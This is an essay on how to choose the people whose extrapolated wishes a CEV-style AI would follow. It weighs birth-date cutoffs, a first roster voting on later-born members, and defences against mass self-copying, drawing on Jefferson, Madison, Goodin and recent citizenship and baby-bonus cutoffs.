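Only couples with two or more later-born children gain. At most 2.9 billion members, or 54% of the roster, could belong to such couples, and only if every couple with later-born children had exactly two. Since many have three or more, the true figure must be well below that. If members cared only about their own household's weight, a vote to admit the later-born would probably fail. (A grandmother who counted her grandchildren would do a different sum.)

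Extrapolated wishes aren't supposed to be that narrow, and many childless people would want the young to have a say. But general concern for others isn't quite enough to make a member favor admitting newcomers, since newcomers take weight from other members, who also matter. The member has to think that equal shares are right, or that leaving people out for their date of birth is wrong.

An early date makes the request harder to grant. By 2045 the roster from 2004 would have shrunk to about 4 billion people, who would become a minority if they voted to admit the more than 5 billion waiting to join.

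Some people who want the base to include animals and digital minds object to relying on members' goodwill at all. They ask us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. On reflection, the chief executive might come to care about everyone else as much as himself, but he might not, and outsiders would have no say. They would be foolish to accept this arrangement if they could be included themselves. The critics add that somebody has to choose whose wishes count before extrapolation starts, so a vote among those already chosen can't settle that question neutrally.

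The comparison with farmed animals is weaker for later-born people, because they are the members' children and grandchildren, and the critics' own evidence is that people care most about those who are close to them and resemble them. Factory farming shows how badly others can fare. A person who has only ever lived as software would have much more to fear from the vote, even if she had not been created for others' use as farmed animals are.

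Wanting someone to be treated well is also different from wanting to give that person a vote. Members could protect animals, as Arbital expects, while giving up little themselves, but admitting anyone new reduces every existing member's share of the vote. Members might guarantee later-born people long and happy lives and still keep every decision for themselves, which may or may not be fair to those born later.

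Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. He is discussing whether programmers should inspect the AI's plans before it acts, but the members of a first roster would hold a similar veto over who joins them. Extrapolation ought to weaken such prejudices, but how much is unknown, and the people shut out could only wait for the members to improve.

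The designers could make it harder to refuse new members by choosing what happens when the existing members don't agree. Under Yudkowsky's first rules on agreement, blocking something takes less support than bringing it about, so a determined minority could keep the later-born out if admission counts as an action. The designers could instead have children join automatically unless the members agree to exclude them, while still requiring agreement to admit copies.

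### How a generous roster could restart the race

A roster whose members would predictably admit everyone alive gives no protection, because people would make copies and wait for the vote. A copy's chance of counting would depend on how the members vote. In the earlier example of two equal groups, copies costing $100 each would be worth making once people put the chance of a vote to admit everyone slightly above one in a thousand.

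The members' self-interest is a good defence against Dr. Evil, since nobody else gains by admitting a trillion copies of him. It is a weaker defence against copies that people like. A widow might ask the members to admit the emulation of her husband, and a company might ask them to admit thousands of loyal workers it had copied from one excellent engineer. Members could grant each request because it seemed reasonable and still end up with a base that nobody would have chosen.

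A low voting threshold for admission could also let a bare majority take control. Suppose admission takes a simple majority, while rewriting the whole process takes 80%. A bloc with 51% of an eight-billion-member roster could admit 11.6 billion copies of its own people, reach 80% and rewrite the process however it liked. To prevent this, admission must require at least as large a vote as any other decision. But an 80% requirement would let just over a fifth of the members keep out every later-born child, unless children join by default.

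Admitting children automatically again gives governments a reason to pay for extra births. The resulting race would be slow and uncertain, and accepting it is probably better than making the admission of people born later depend on a vote, as long as copies remain excluded.

Those who want every sentient being in the base propose admitting each one automatically. At each moment, the AI would act on the wishes of everyone who then exists, including any minds its last action created. They reject a rule under which the AI would satisfy whoever is expected to exist after it acts, because it could then fill the world with minds that are very easy to please. Under their own rule, existing members would know that each new mind gets a say, so they would be careful about what they let the AI create.

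That safeguard works only once the AI is running and can stop people from creating minds against the members' wishes. Nobody has that control before switch-on, and Dr. Evil's archive would be in the base from the start. A dated roster could cover the years before switch-on, and automatic admission could apply to minds that come into existence afterwards.

### Telling a child from a copy

Suppose a community of 100 people has a cutoff in 2025 and switches on its AI in 2045. By then there are 40 later-born people. Dr. Evil, who is one of the hundred, has made 5,000 copies of himself. If everyone counted, he and his copies would hold 97% of the base. With a first roster, the AI would proceed as follows:

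1. It extrapolates the original 100 and nobody else.
2. It works out whether they would want the 40 later-born people to join. Say that 90 would.
3. It works out separately whether they would want the 5,000 copies to join. Only Dr. Evil would.
4. It extrapolates the resulting base of 140 people and uses their wishes to settle everything else.

Dr. Evil ends up with one share in 140. Whether to admit the children and whether to admit the copies have to be separate questions because, if the only choice were to admit everyone or no one, parents could get their children in only by letting in the copies too.

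The AI also has to sort the candidates accurately. If it mistook 1% of the copies for later-born people, 50 would get in, and Dr. Evil's side would make up 27% of a base of 190. With a trillion copies and 8.3 billion real people, keeping the copies below 1% of the base would require an error rate no higher than about one in 12,000. If the AI turned away real later-born people at that rate, it would exclude about 240,000 of the 2.9 billion. A later round could admit them, so the AI should turn away doubtful cases.

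Several tests look workable until someone tries to get round them.

| Test for joining | Whom it wrongly turns away | Whom it wrongly lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Grew in a human womb | A person who began life as software, created for her own sake | Babies whom a government paid for to gain weight |
| Has an adult mind | Every child | Every copy of an adult |
| Shares no memories with a member | A copy who has lived apart for thirty years | New minds designed to agree with their maker |
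| Nobody created it to gain weight | A child whose parents had her partly for that reason | Copies made as cheap labour |

The adult-mind test resembles an idea that Yudkowsky floats for infants. Humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any other mind to grow into one before choosing its own path, much as a six-year-old must first become an adult. As an entry rule, this would delay the children and admit all 5,000 copies at once, though it may be sensible for infants.

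Combining the womb test with the memory test would correctly admit the 40, including any born through IVF, and refuse the 5,000. It would also admit a clone of Dr. Evil who had grown up from a baby in the ordinary way, since he would have Dr. Evil's genes but none of his memories. An original member who had since moved from a body to a computer would already be on the roster, so he would not need to pass either test, but the AI would have to check that only one version of him claimed the place.

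The copy who has lived apart for thirty years is the hardest case. She may have a different career and a family, and she may detest the man she was copied from. The members could admit her as a new person. But if they did so under a published rule, Dr. Evil would know how long his copies had to wait or, if the rule counted hours of experience, how fast a computer he needed to run them on.

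## Whether leaving out later-born people is fair

Dr. Evil's copies have a weak claim to a place in the extrapolation base, because he made them to reduce everyone else's weight. A past cutoff would also exclude a girl born in 2028, who was not created for that purpose, and a first roster might make her wait for other people's permission to join. Supporters of cutoffs usually answer that the members will look after her. Whether that is enough depends partly on which future people are meant, because their positions can differ greatly.

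### Three kinds of outsider

Suppose the cutoff is May 2004 and the AI is switched on at the start of 2045. A girl born in 2028 is 16 by then and counts as a later-born person. A boy due in March 2045 is not yet born, so even a rule that counted everyone alive at switch-on would omit him. Other people might never exist, such as the great-grandchildren the girl would have in one of the worlds the AI could bring about.

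| | Later-born people | People born after switch-on | People who might never exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the AI examine their minds at switch-on? | Yes | No | No |
| Will they exist whatever the AI does? | They already do | Mostly only those conceived by then | No |
| Can they protest or resist before switch-on? | Yes, if old enough | No | No |
| Would counting everyone alive at switch-on include them? | Yes | No | No |

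Several arguments for ignoring future people work only for people who don't exist yet. One is that the builders need only the cooperation of people who are present. But in 2045 the later-born would include everyone under 40, and so most of the world's soldiers and probably many of the engineers building the AI. Another argument is that including people about to be born would hardly change the result. That is plausible for the roughly 130 million people born in the year after switch-on, who would add less than 1.5% to a base of everyone alive, but not for the later-born in 2045, who would outnumber the members.

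Birth is an awkward cutoff because, when the AI is switched on, about 100 million women would be pregnant with a child they will give birth to. Someone would have to decide whether those children already count as members, and either decision would mean taking a side in the dispute over abortion.

A more radical argument is that our decisions cannot harm most future people at all. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö makes this argument about politics in general in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*. He separates people who will exist whichever way a decision goes from people who owe their existence to it. A major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after a few generations almost everyone alive owes their existence to the policy. Suppose we bury nuclear waste carelessly, and people centuries later have lives that are worse than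 they might have been but still worth living. None of them can complain on their own behalf, because a more careful policy would have led to other people being born instead. Tännsjö thinks the carelessness is still wrong, but not because it wrongs any particular person.

The same excuse for a cutoff has force only for people born long after switch-on, whose existence depends on what the AI does. If the authorities announced a cutoff in 2030, couples would change their plans, and a girl born in 2036 might owe her existence to the announcement. But the AI would exclude her in 2045, when she is already eight or nine, and it could count her then without undoing her birth.

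Giving a say to people who might never exist leads to a different problem. Tännsjö imagines a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion other people whose lives are barely worth living. If every possible person has a representative, the eleven billion win. He considers giving more votes to those with more to gain. That would reverse this result, but a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still outvote any smaller happy one. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and Tännsjö accepts it, though many don't. Designers who wanted to include possible people would therefore have to settle a hard moral question before the extrapolation began, although CEV is supposed to leave such questions to the people it extrapolates.

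### Members as proxies

The main defence of leaving out later-born people is that members care about them. A mother's extrapolated wishes include wishes for her daughter, so the AI would serve the daughter without including her in the base. Those who defend counting only the living make the same argument about people not yet born, animals and the environment. They concede that the result may not be perfectly fair, and think humanity should settle for good enough. Most people also want later generations to be free to change, so a faithful extrapolation should leave room for that.

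The defence is strongest when the alternative is someone inflating the base with copies. If there were no cutoff and Dr. Evil added his trillion copies, the girl born in 2028 would be one of ten billion people who together made up about 1% of the base. With a cutoff she is left out, but her parents and people like them make up all of it, so it would be sensible for her to prefer the cutoff. She would not have this reason to prefer it if the AI could tell children from copies and admit only the children.

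In a comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, AlexMennen took the idea to its limit, proposing that a programmer should have the AI follow the programmer's own wishes, because anyone tempted to use humanity's average wishes evidently cares what other people want. Roko doubted that people would agree so closely after extrapolation, and imagined Bob, a fundamentalist who wants the AI to build hell and throw AlexMennen into it. AlexMennen then amended his claim, saying he wanted people to get what they want in ways that conflict as little as possible with what others want.

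That amendment leaves open what happens when the conflict is large. A guardian acts for a person who can't act for herself. The political philosopher Robert Goodin writes in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that a guardian has to know what is in the person's interests and be able to act on them even when his own interests differ. We usually choose close relatives or friends because they are most likely to manage both. Democracies treat young children similarly, assuming that their parents' votes cover them.

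Extrapolated members would probably know enough to represent the later-born, since they would understand them better than any real guardian understands a ward. It is less certain that they would act on that knowledge. Suppose the AI could end ageing. The members, all over 40, own most of the houses and companies and hold most of the high offices, and they would no longer die of old age and pass them on. The later-born would like a limit on how long anyone can keep such things. A member who loves his daughter could oppose the limit and give her a house, but that would not help young people whose parents have no house to give.

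If members use some fraction of their influence for what later-born people want, the later-born in effect hold that share of the base. In 2045, with about 4 billion members and more than 5 billion later-born people, equal treatment would require that share to be above 5/9, or about 56%. People rarely give more than half of anything to those outside their family. Most of this influence would also come from parents, because a childless member could keep all of hers for her own causes.

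Even if parents represented their children perfectly, the cutoff would still shift weight between countries. Niger has about 28 million people, and roughly five in eight of them were born after May 2004. Japan has about 122 million, and fewer than one in five were. If the AI were switched on today with everyone counted, Niger would have about 19% of the two countries' combined weight. Under the 2004 cutoff it would have about 10%, because some 10 million adults would represent the whole country, against about 100 million in Japan. Nigerien parents could use all their influence on behalf of their children and still have only 10%. To make up the difference, Japanese members would have to care about children in Niger as much as about their own.

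The defence also weakens as the years pass. From about the late 2030s, most newborns will have two parents born after 2004. By 2045 more than a billion children would have no parent in the base and would have to rely on their grandparents.

### A tyranny of the present

Some critics reject proxies on principle. They worry about a tyranny of the present, in which living people adopt policies radically unjust to future people, and perhaps even to people who could have existed but never will. They think it is a matter of chance whether someone died last month or will be born next month, and that this shouldn't determine whose wishes count.

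One reply accepts the charge. If Rome had survived and conquered the world, the reply goes, an AI extrapolating the Romans should follow Roman ethics and reflect the Roman population. The outcome would probably be very good, though we would dislike some of it. On this view there is no neutral standpoint from which to run the extrapolation, so we should want the present to rule to the extent that our considered values favour it.

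This is a reasonable answer to people born after switch-on, since somebody's wishes have to come first. It is a poor answer to the 17-year-old, who is already alive at switch-on. She is like a young Roman in a Rome that extrapolated only its citizens over 40, rather than someone born centuries later.

A voting age is easier to justify than a cutoff date because everyone waits the same number of years and then votes, while a person born after the cutoff is never included. A defender of the cutoff might point out that democracies already refuse the vote to the young with little trouble. But that is partly because children have almost no political power, which doesn't make the exclusion fair.

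### The reasons for counting infants

The reasons that Arbital gives for counting very young children and uncontacted tribes apply at least as well to later-born people.

The most important reason for including infants is that they will live in the future the AI shapes. Later-born people will too, and if ageing continues, they can expect to live in it longer than the members. Someone aged 17 can expect about 60 more years, while a 70-year-old can expect about 15. Later-born people are also alive, so ignoring them would be harsh, and the adults among them have enough power to make it dangerous. Most members have later-born relatives and might take offence on their behalf, and the excluded could take offence themselves.

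A defender of a past date can answer the last reason, the simplicity of the boundary, by pointing out that "born before May 2004" is as short a rule as "alive now". But strangers also have to agree on the rule without bargaining, and people who would all accept "everyone alive" could argue for years about whether the date should be 2000, 2004 or 2010.

Arbital also argues that dead people and intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe can be left out because, if including them is a good idea, the members' extrapolated wishes will do it anyway. The same argument could apply to infants, yet Arbital includes them rather than trusting the adults to add them. Anyone who agrees with Arbital about including a baby born in 2044 has little reason to exclude the baby's 17-year-old sister and rely on the members' goodwill to add her.

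The tests give less support for including people born after switch-on. These people will live in the result, but they are not yet alive to be ignored, and there is no simple boundary around them. People who might never exist pass none of the tests. Working copies of Dr. Evil are arguably alive and would be present in the future, so although the tests can show that setting the cutoff in the past treats people badly, they don't show how to keep the copies out.

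### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the living

The question of what one generation may impose on another is much older than CEV. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789 as France was drafting a constitution, Jefferson said the question seemed never to have been raised. He started from the principle that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. He argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so the living can't owe them obedience.

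Jefferson imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the yearly interest equalled the entire rent from the land of France. He asked whether the French would then have to leave and hand their country to the lenders. He thought not, because their rights to the soil came from nature and not from the kings.

Jefferson used the naturalist Buffon's table of deaths to work out how long a generation may bind itself. He calculated that in a society with a constant number of births and the table's death rates, half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that any debt, law or constitution expired at the end of that term, and that enforcing it for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

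The members of a 2004 roster would still be alive at switch-on, so the dead would not be ruling the living. But later-born people would be among the living too, and by Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living, a woman born in 2005 would have as much right to it in 2045 as a man of 70. Jefferson did exclude people under 21, so a girl of 17 would have to wait four years, but a 2004 cutoff would exclude her permanently.

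His method also gives a rough limit on how old a cutoff can be, because the choice of a date would lapse once half the adults alive on that date had died. At modern death rates this takes closer to 40 years than 19, so a 2004 cutoff would expire in the early 2040s, shortly before the AI is switched on in Wei Dai's story.

Jefferson's most useful point for a first roster is that the power to repeal an old law doesn't leave a later generation as free as an expiry date would, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them and private interests lead them astray. Automatic admission of the later-born is like an expiry date. Letting members vote to admit them is like relying on repeal, except that the later-born would have no vote. Extrapolation might remove bribery, but it would not make the interests of members and non-members the same.

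Madison's reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, was polite but sceptical. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, and that earlier people's improvements place an obligation on those who benefit from them. He added that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invader, are for the good of people not yet born. A defender of a past date could add that older people built most of what the AI will inherit, which might justify giving them something in return. But Madison wanted the burden on the living to be no greater than the benefit they had received, and by 2045 the later-born would also have built a good deal, possibly including the AI.

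Madison also feared that, as each 19-year term ran out, property rights would lapse unless people renewed the laws in time, and that people who wanted to restore the old rules would fight violently with those who wanted new ones. CEV would face a similar danger if the AI repeated the extrapolation at fixed intervals to give people born after switch-on a say. Before each repetition, groups could create more members to increase their influence, unless the AI prevented it.

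Madison's own solution was tacit assent. Newcomers to a society accept its constitution if they don't object, since otherwise everyone would have to approve every law again each time a child came of age. This is a fair account of how people come to live under rules they had no part in making, but it doesn't fit a permanent exclusion, because people who come of age are bound by earlier majority decisions and then belong to the society that makes the next ones. Madison also inferred assent only where nobody dissents, and several billion people shut out by their date of birth would very probably dissent. In New Caledonia, for instance, a frozen electoral roll became a bitter political issue.

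### Everyone whose interests are affected

Goodin's work on who should have a vote gives later-born people a more direct claim. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) defends the principle that a democracy should include everyone whose interests its decisions affect. The version he repeats in 2011 covers anyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which in practice means everybody in the world voting on everything. A decision about what a superintelligence will do is a very clear case, since it would affect almost everyone.

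Goodin objects to the view that a people is whatever group history has produced, and that democracy concerns only how its members make decisions together. On that view, he argues, nobody could have demanded votes for women or the working class in the name of democracy. Someone who defended a 2004 cutoff by saying that every list has to start somewhere would face the same objection.

He admits that people who don't yet exist can't vote in present elections. This justifies leaving out people born after the AI is switched on, but not those born between the cutoff date and switch-on, who would already be alive.

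But Goodin's argument is weak against inflation. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake in a decision will vote at random and cancel one another out. He notes that this fails if their votes are not random, and Dr. Evil's copies would all vote the same way. They would also have a stake in the outcome, so a principle that includes everyone affected would include them. His argument shows what is wrong with a past date but doesn't offer a safe replacement.

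*Defining the demos* rejects the principle that everyone affected should have a vote. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everything with interests is an agent. It says we should instead limit what a group may do to outsiders, just as an individual may run his own life as long as he doesn't injure others. For CEV, this would allow a restricted base if the AI could not harm anyone outside it.

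That would protect the later-born from the worst outcomes, and would help people born after switch-on, whom no membership rule can include. But a group can leave outsiders alone only if it has affairs of its own to manage, and the members of the base would be deciding the future of the whole world. Somebody would also have to define harm before the extrapolation began. The emphasis on agents gives no reason to exclude a woman of 39, though it might give a reason to exclude infants, unless the AI's model of how they would grow up counts as an agent.

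*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad version of the principle is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle can then no longer do its original job of drawing boundaries between groups of voters. It adds that if people get a say because of their interests, there is no obvious reason to give them equal shares. Tännsjö likewise thinks that, if democracy is a way of adding up interests, each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. Weighting people by the years they have left would give the 17-year-old, who has no say under a past cutoff date, about four times the say of a 70-year-old. If the AI ended ageing, their stakes might be nearly equal, which would favour counting them equally.

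Tännsjö also warns that including only some of the people affected may bias a decision in favour of those included, and suggests that if we can't include everyone, it might be better to include no one. For the distant future, he prefers to treat democracy as a way of finding the right answer. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large group is almost always right. If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

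If CEV works like this, leaving out the young might do no harm, because the members would reach the correct answer without them. This would be the strongest fairness argument for a past cutoff date, but it requires that the disputed questions have correct answers and that the members' mistakes don't share a common cause. If everyone in the base is 40 or older, they could easily share the mistakes of their age group, particularly about how much older people should keep.

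### The comparison with a will

Gunnar Zarncke's comparison of the base to an estate seems at first to favour a cutoff. Many people accept that children born after a death should benefit only through their parents' shares, and don't feel that this wrongs the children.

The comparison fails in several ways. A father who inherits money still has it when his daughter is born, and can spend it on her for years or leave it to her. A member's influence on CEV may end when the AI works out the result, leaving nothing to hand down. Wills also often let a dead heir's children take his share. If members must be alive at switch-on, a later-born orphan gets nothing through her parents, and neither does a child whose parents were both born after the cutoff.

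Heirs usually receive an estate fairly soon after the death, so few children are born in between, whereas a 2004 cutoff and a 2045 switch-on would leave a gap of 41 years. Many legal systems also treat a child conceived before the death but born after it as an heir in her own right. None of the proposed cutoffs would be as generous to a child in the womb on the cutoff date.

Jefferson's view of inheritance raises a deeper objection. He argued that a dead owner's land returns to society, which consists of the living, and that children inherit it by that society's law and not by natural right. The terms of inheritance then depend on rules people make, which seems to support Zarncke, but only the living make those rules. If the future is like land in this respect, nobody can leave it to a chosen list of heirs, and everyone alive when the AI is switched on holds it jointly, whenever they were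 born. A family trust that treated later children equally would be closer to this, but it would still need a founder who had something to give away.

### What the excluded would have to accept

The various dates place quite different demands on the people they leave out.

| Rule | Who is left out in 2045 | What they would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive at switch-on | People not yet born | Living with wishes that others settled before their birth |
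| Past date (2004) | Everyone under 40 | Permanent exclusion, although they did nothing wrong |
| Announced future date (2040) | Children under five | Exclusion that their parents could foresee |
| Secret date (2040) | Children under five | Exclusion that nobody could foresee or contest in advance |
| Random date (2025 to 2045) | Depends on the draw | The luck of the draw, with worse odds the later they were born |
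| First roster (2004) | Everyone under 40, at first | Waiting, and perhaps depending on members' votes |

An announced future date is the gentlest of the fixed cutoffs, but it offers the weakest protection from copies. A six-year-old gains little from being included if Dr. Evil holds nearly all the weight through his copies. Advance notice also helps her less than it helps her parents, because they could decide whether to have a child before the date and she had no say in when she was born.

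The random date spreads the risk of being left out unevenly. If every day from 2025 to 2045 is equally likely, someone born at the start of 2028 has an 85% chance of being included, while someone born at the start of 2044 has a 5% chance.

A cutoff on the day of the announcement would be easy to agree on, because everyone then alive is a member and the people who will lose by it have not yet been born. If the announcement came in 2030, those people would be children and teenagers by 2045, and they could fairly complain that nobody had spoken for them. Admitting them automatically when the AI is switched on would answer the complaint, but a vote among the members would answer it only if the members agreed to admit them.

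## What citizenship and birth-date cutoffs show

Governments have tied money, votes and citizenship to dates of birth and arrival, which gave people good reasons to qualify. The contest model predicts a race to qualify before an announced date whenever a place in the base is worth more than it costs to create. Past cutoffs can't test this for copies, because nobody has made one, but they can test it for births. They also provide evidence on whether authorities keep the date they first set.

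### Births moved to meet a date

In May 2004 the Australian government promised parents A$3,000, a payment soon known as the Baby Bonus, for every child born on or after 1 July. Couples expecting a baby in late June had seven weeks to react. *Born on the first of July* (Gans and Leigh 2009) compares daily births in the fortnights before and after that date with births on the same days in other years back to 1975, allowing for public holidays and the longer-term trend.

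Births fell sharply at the end of June, and then more children were born on 1 July than on any other day in thirty years. Martin (2006) reports 490 births on 30 June and 978 the next day. Gans and Leigh estimate that parents moved over 1,000 births, about a quarter of them by more than a week, mostly by rescheduling inductions and caesarean sections.

The parents did this for a fairly small sum. The bonus replaced an older payment and a tax refund, so the average family with a baby born in June 2004 would have gained only about A$900 from the change, according to *Baby Bonuses* (Deutscher and Breunig, 2016). The paper also compares this change with two others to payments at birth. The last column gives the share of births that parents delayed in the fortnight before each change.

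| Date of the change | Gain per birth (2004 dollars) | Births delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1996 | A$1,030 | 4% |
| 1 July 2004 | A$877 on average | 10% |
| 1 July 2006 | A$780 | 6% |

The 2006 change raised the bonus, and parents delayed births again, as doctors had warned the government they would. Gans, in Crikey, put the number of delayed births at about 687, compared with 1,167 in 2004. The payment was smaller in 2006 than in 1996 but moved a larger share of births. Deutscher and Breunig suggest that this may be partly because caesareans rose from around 20% to 30% of births over the period. A scheduled birth takes little effort to move, and the model predicts a bigger response when births are easier to move.

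This is strong evidence that people respond to a date within weeks, for modest rewards and without anyone organising them. It is weaker evidence about a cutoff for the extrapolation base, because Australian parents had to delay births to qualify for a new benefit, while parents trying to beat a membership cutoff would have to bring births forward, which is harder and riskier. Deutscher and Breunig cite research on parents who brought births forward because of American tax rules, which found a relatively small effect and lower birthweights. The babies whose births Australian parents delayed tended to be heavier, and Deutscher and Breunig found no clear sign of later harm to their health or schooling.

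The other reason is that all 1,000 babies would have been born anyway. This matters less than it seems for a membership cutoff, because a baby born on 30 June instead of 2 July would become a member if the cutoff fell between those dates. Likewise, a couple who had a child in 2039 instead of 2042 would add a member under a 2040 cutoff, even if their family ended up no larger.

The bonus also eventually produced extra babies. The e61 Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, estimates that births rose by 6.5%, or about 16,250 in the first year, and that the women concerned had 6.8% more children by 2022. Because the government paid for every birth, including those that would have happened anyway, it spent about A$50,000 for each additional one. *Future of Bonus Babies* (Akyol and Vergili, 2026) points out that children conceived in response to the May announcement could not be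 born until about February 2005.

These figures suggest that a baby race would be slow. In the example, two equal groups of 4 billion each have about 65 million births a year. If one group raised its births by 6.5% for ten years, it would gain about 42 million members, and its share of the base would rise from 50% to about 50.3%. At A$50,000 per baby, this would cost A$2.1 trillion. The price per baby is below the $100,000 at which the example's groups start to add members, so a government might well think it worth paying. But it would have to pay far more than Australia did to change the result much.

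Akyol and Vergili also followed the bonus children into early adulthood. They found no clear difference in school dropout, work or study, income support or disability support between children born just after February 2005 and those born just before. They could estimate how many additional children there were, but none of their measures distinguished those children from the rest. An AI told to exclude anyone whose parents were trying to beat a cutoff date would have the same difficulty identifying them, unless it could determine the parents' motives.

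### Thirty days' notice in the United States

An order that President Donald Trump signed on 20 January 2025 is a more direct comparison. It denied citizenship at birth to children born in the United States if the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident and the mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), it applied only to births more than 30 days after the order, so it did not cover children born on or before 19 February.

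Within days, a New Jersey clinic was seeing unusually high demand for early deliveries, mostly from Indian women in the eighth or ninth month of pregnancy, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. One couple asked for an early delivery although their baby was not due until March. A Texas obstetrician quoted by Ritam Digital (2025) had spoken to 15 to 20 couples in two days and was warning them of the risks of early delivery to mother and baby. Chen's *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese parents planning on US-born babies face limbo* describes a woman in California who was due one day after the deadline and desperate for the baby to come early.

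These reports describe what a few parents wanted and don't show how many doctors agreed. Another doctor, quoted by Medical Dialogues, warned colleagues that they could face malpractice claims until the child turned 18. American citizenship is probably worth far more to a family than A$900, so there might have been many early births if obstetricians had been willing. Australian obstetricians only had to postpone a procedure by a few days. Anyone making copies of an emulation wouldn't need a doctor's consent.

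Thirty days' notice also limited the race more than ten years' notice would have. No couple could conceive and have a child in time, so only women already close to giving birth could act. A cutoff for the extrapolation base announced less than about eight months ahead would likewise leave no time to conceive extra babies, but it would not stop people from making extra copies, which could take far less time.

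The parents were also racing to beat a date that never took effect. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order on 23 January, but women kept asking for early deliveries. In June 2025 the Supreme Court partly lifted the nationwide blocks (Dwyer and Hutzler 2025, *Supreme Court, in birthright citizenship case, limits judges' power*), and parents began to fear a new date, 27 July. *'My Child is Now a Political Debate'* (Ansari and Strum 2025) describes a mother whose first child was due ten days after it. But another nationwide injunction stopped the order from taking effect anywhere while the case continued (law-firm note, *Supreme Court Preserves Birthright Citizenship*, 2026).

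On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the order in *Trump v. Barbara*. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision* that five justices thought it violated the Fourteenth Amendment. A sixth, Brett Kavanaugh, thought it violated only a federal statute, which Congress could amend. In August the White House issued a further order, *Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2026). Its listed cases include some births through paid surrogates and births in territories where no federal statute confers citizenship.

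A mother who had given birth a month early in February 2025 would therefore have taken the risk for nothing, since her child would have been a citizen anyway, but she couldn't have known that. Parents acted on the chance that the date would stand, just as groups in the contest model start adding members when they think a cutoff is likely enough. The comparison fails when it comes to remedies, because parents could appeal to a constitution and a court, and the ruling came while the children were still babies. If an AI had already acted on the wishes of a restricted base, a court might have no way to undo what the AI had done.

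### Italy's overnight decree

Italy restricted citizenship by descent without notice. Under its 1992 citizenship law, descendants of emigrants could claim citizenship however many generations had passed. The government replaced this rule with a decree on 28 March 2025 that took effect the next day, and parliament made the decree permanent law on 23 May, as the legal commentary *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis* describes. People born abroad who hold another nationality now generally count as never having acquired Italian citizenship. Exceptions include people with a parent or grandparent who held only Italian citizenship, and people whose claims were filed by 11:59 p.m. Rome time on 27 March, the day before the decree.

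The government wanted to prevent a rush of applications. An ordinary bill would have given people months to file while parliament debated, so the government set a deadline that had already passed when the public heard of it. The Court of Turin (2025) considered one family's claim filed on 28 March, one day too late, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the new rule was valid.

Italy's Constitutional Court rejected the Turin court's objections on 30 April 2026, finding some unfounded and others inadmissible (Corte costituzionale, 2026). On 23 July it took up similar cases from Mantua and Campobasso and asked the European Union's Court of Justice to interpret the relevant EU law (Corte costituzionale, *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia*, 2026). Italian citizens are also EU citizens, so the decree affects both statuses. *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis* (Scotti, 2026)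 asks whether the Italian court is having second thoughts, but notes that it repeated its earlier view of the merits. The cutoff date has survived so far, with one serious challenge left.

Critics of the reform object mainly to its retroactive effect. The article *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell'Unione* (2026) argues that the reform provides no individual examination of people's cases and no real transitional rules. Preventing a rush of applications required this, because any grace period long enough to be fair to a family gathering its great-grandfather's documents would also have given everybody else time to apply.

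The exception for earlier claims also favoured people who had filed early, whatever their reason. An Italian ruling of July 2025, discussed in *Iure sanguinis e discrezionalità legislativa*, confirmed that the new rules did not apply to cases already before the courts. Descendants of emigrants from other countries may decide to apply now in case those countries adopt similar rules. A cutoff for the extrapolation base that exempted anyone already registered would similarly reward people who acted on the first rumour.

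In Italy, people rushed to file papers about ancestors who had lived long before, and no one created a person to qualify, as someone might under CEV. The decree was harsher in one respect than a past birth-date cutoff, because it took away a claim that many people had held since birth, whereas a girl born in 2028 would never have had a place under a 2004 cutoff. But an Italian descendant could have applied before the decree, and the girl would have no way to meet the cutoff.

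### The date Congress kept moving

A past cutoff date prevents a race only if people believe it won't change. Under a United States immigration provision called registry, an immigrant without legal status can become a permanent resident if he entered the country before a certain date and has lived there ever since. Congress created registry in 1929 and has since moved the date four times. Luce (2021), a lawyer who works on adoptees' rights, lists most of the changes, and the table adds one from 1958.

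| Year Congress acted | Date of entry required | Years of residence this meant at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3 June 1921 | About 8 |
| 1940 | 1 July 1924 | About 16 |
| 1958 | 28 June 1940 | About 18 |
| 1965 | 30 June 1948 | About 17 |
| 1986 | 1 January 1972 | About 15 |

Someone who arrived the day after a deadline could reasonably hope that Congress would move it, but the wait could last decades. A person who just missed the 1924 date waited until 1958, and one who just missed the 1948 date waited until 1986. Since the late 1990s, according to Luce, members of Congress have introduced bills to move the date in nearly every session. Most proposed 1 January 1986, and at least one proposed a date that would move forward automatically for five years. None had passed when Luce wrote. While the 1972 date stands, anyone applying in 2026 needs at least 54 years of residence.

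The American Immigration Council's *Legalization Through "Registry"* (2021) argued that Congress could make large numbers of people eligible for legalization "by doing nothing more than changing a date in current immigration law". A cutoff for the extrapolation base would be just as easy to change, which is a weakness if it is meant to convince people that nobody will change it.

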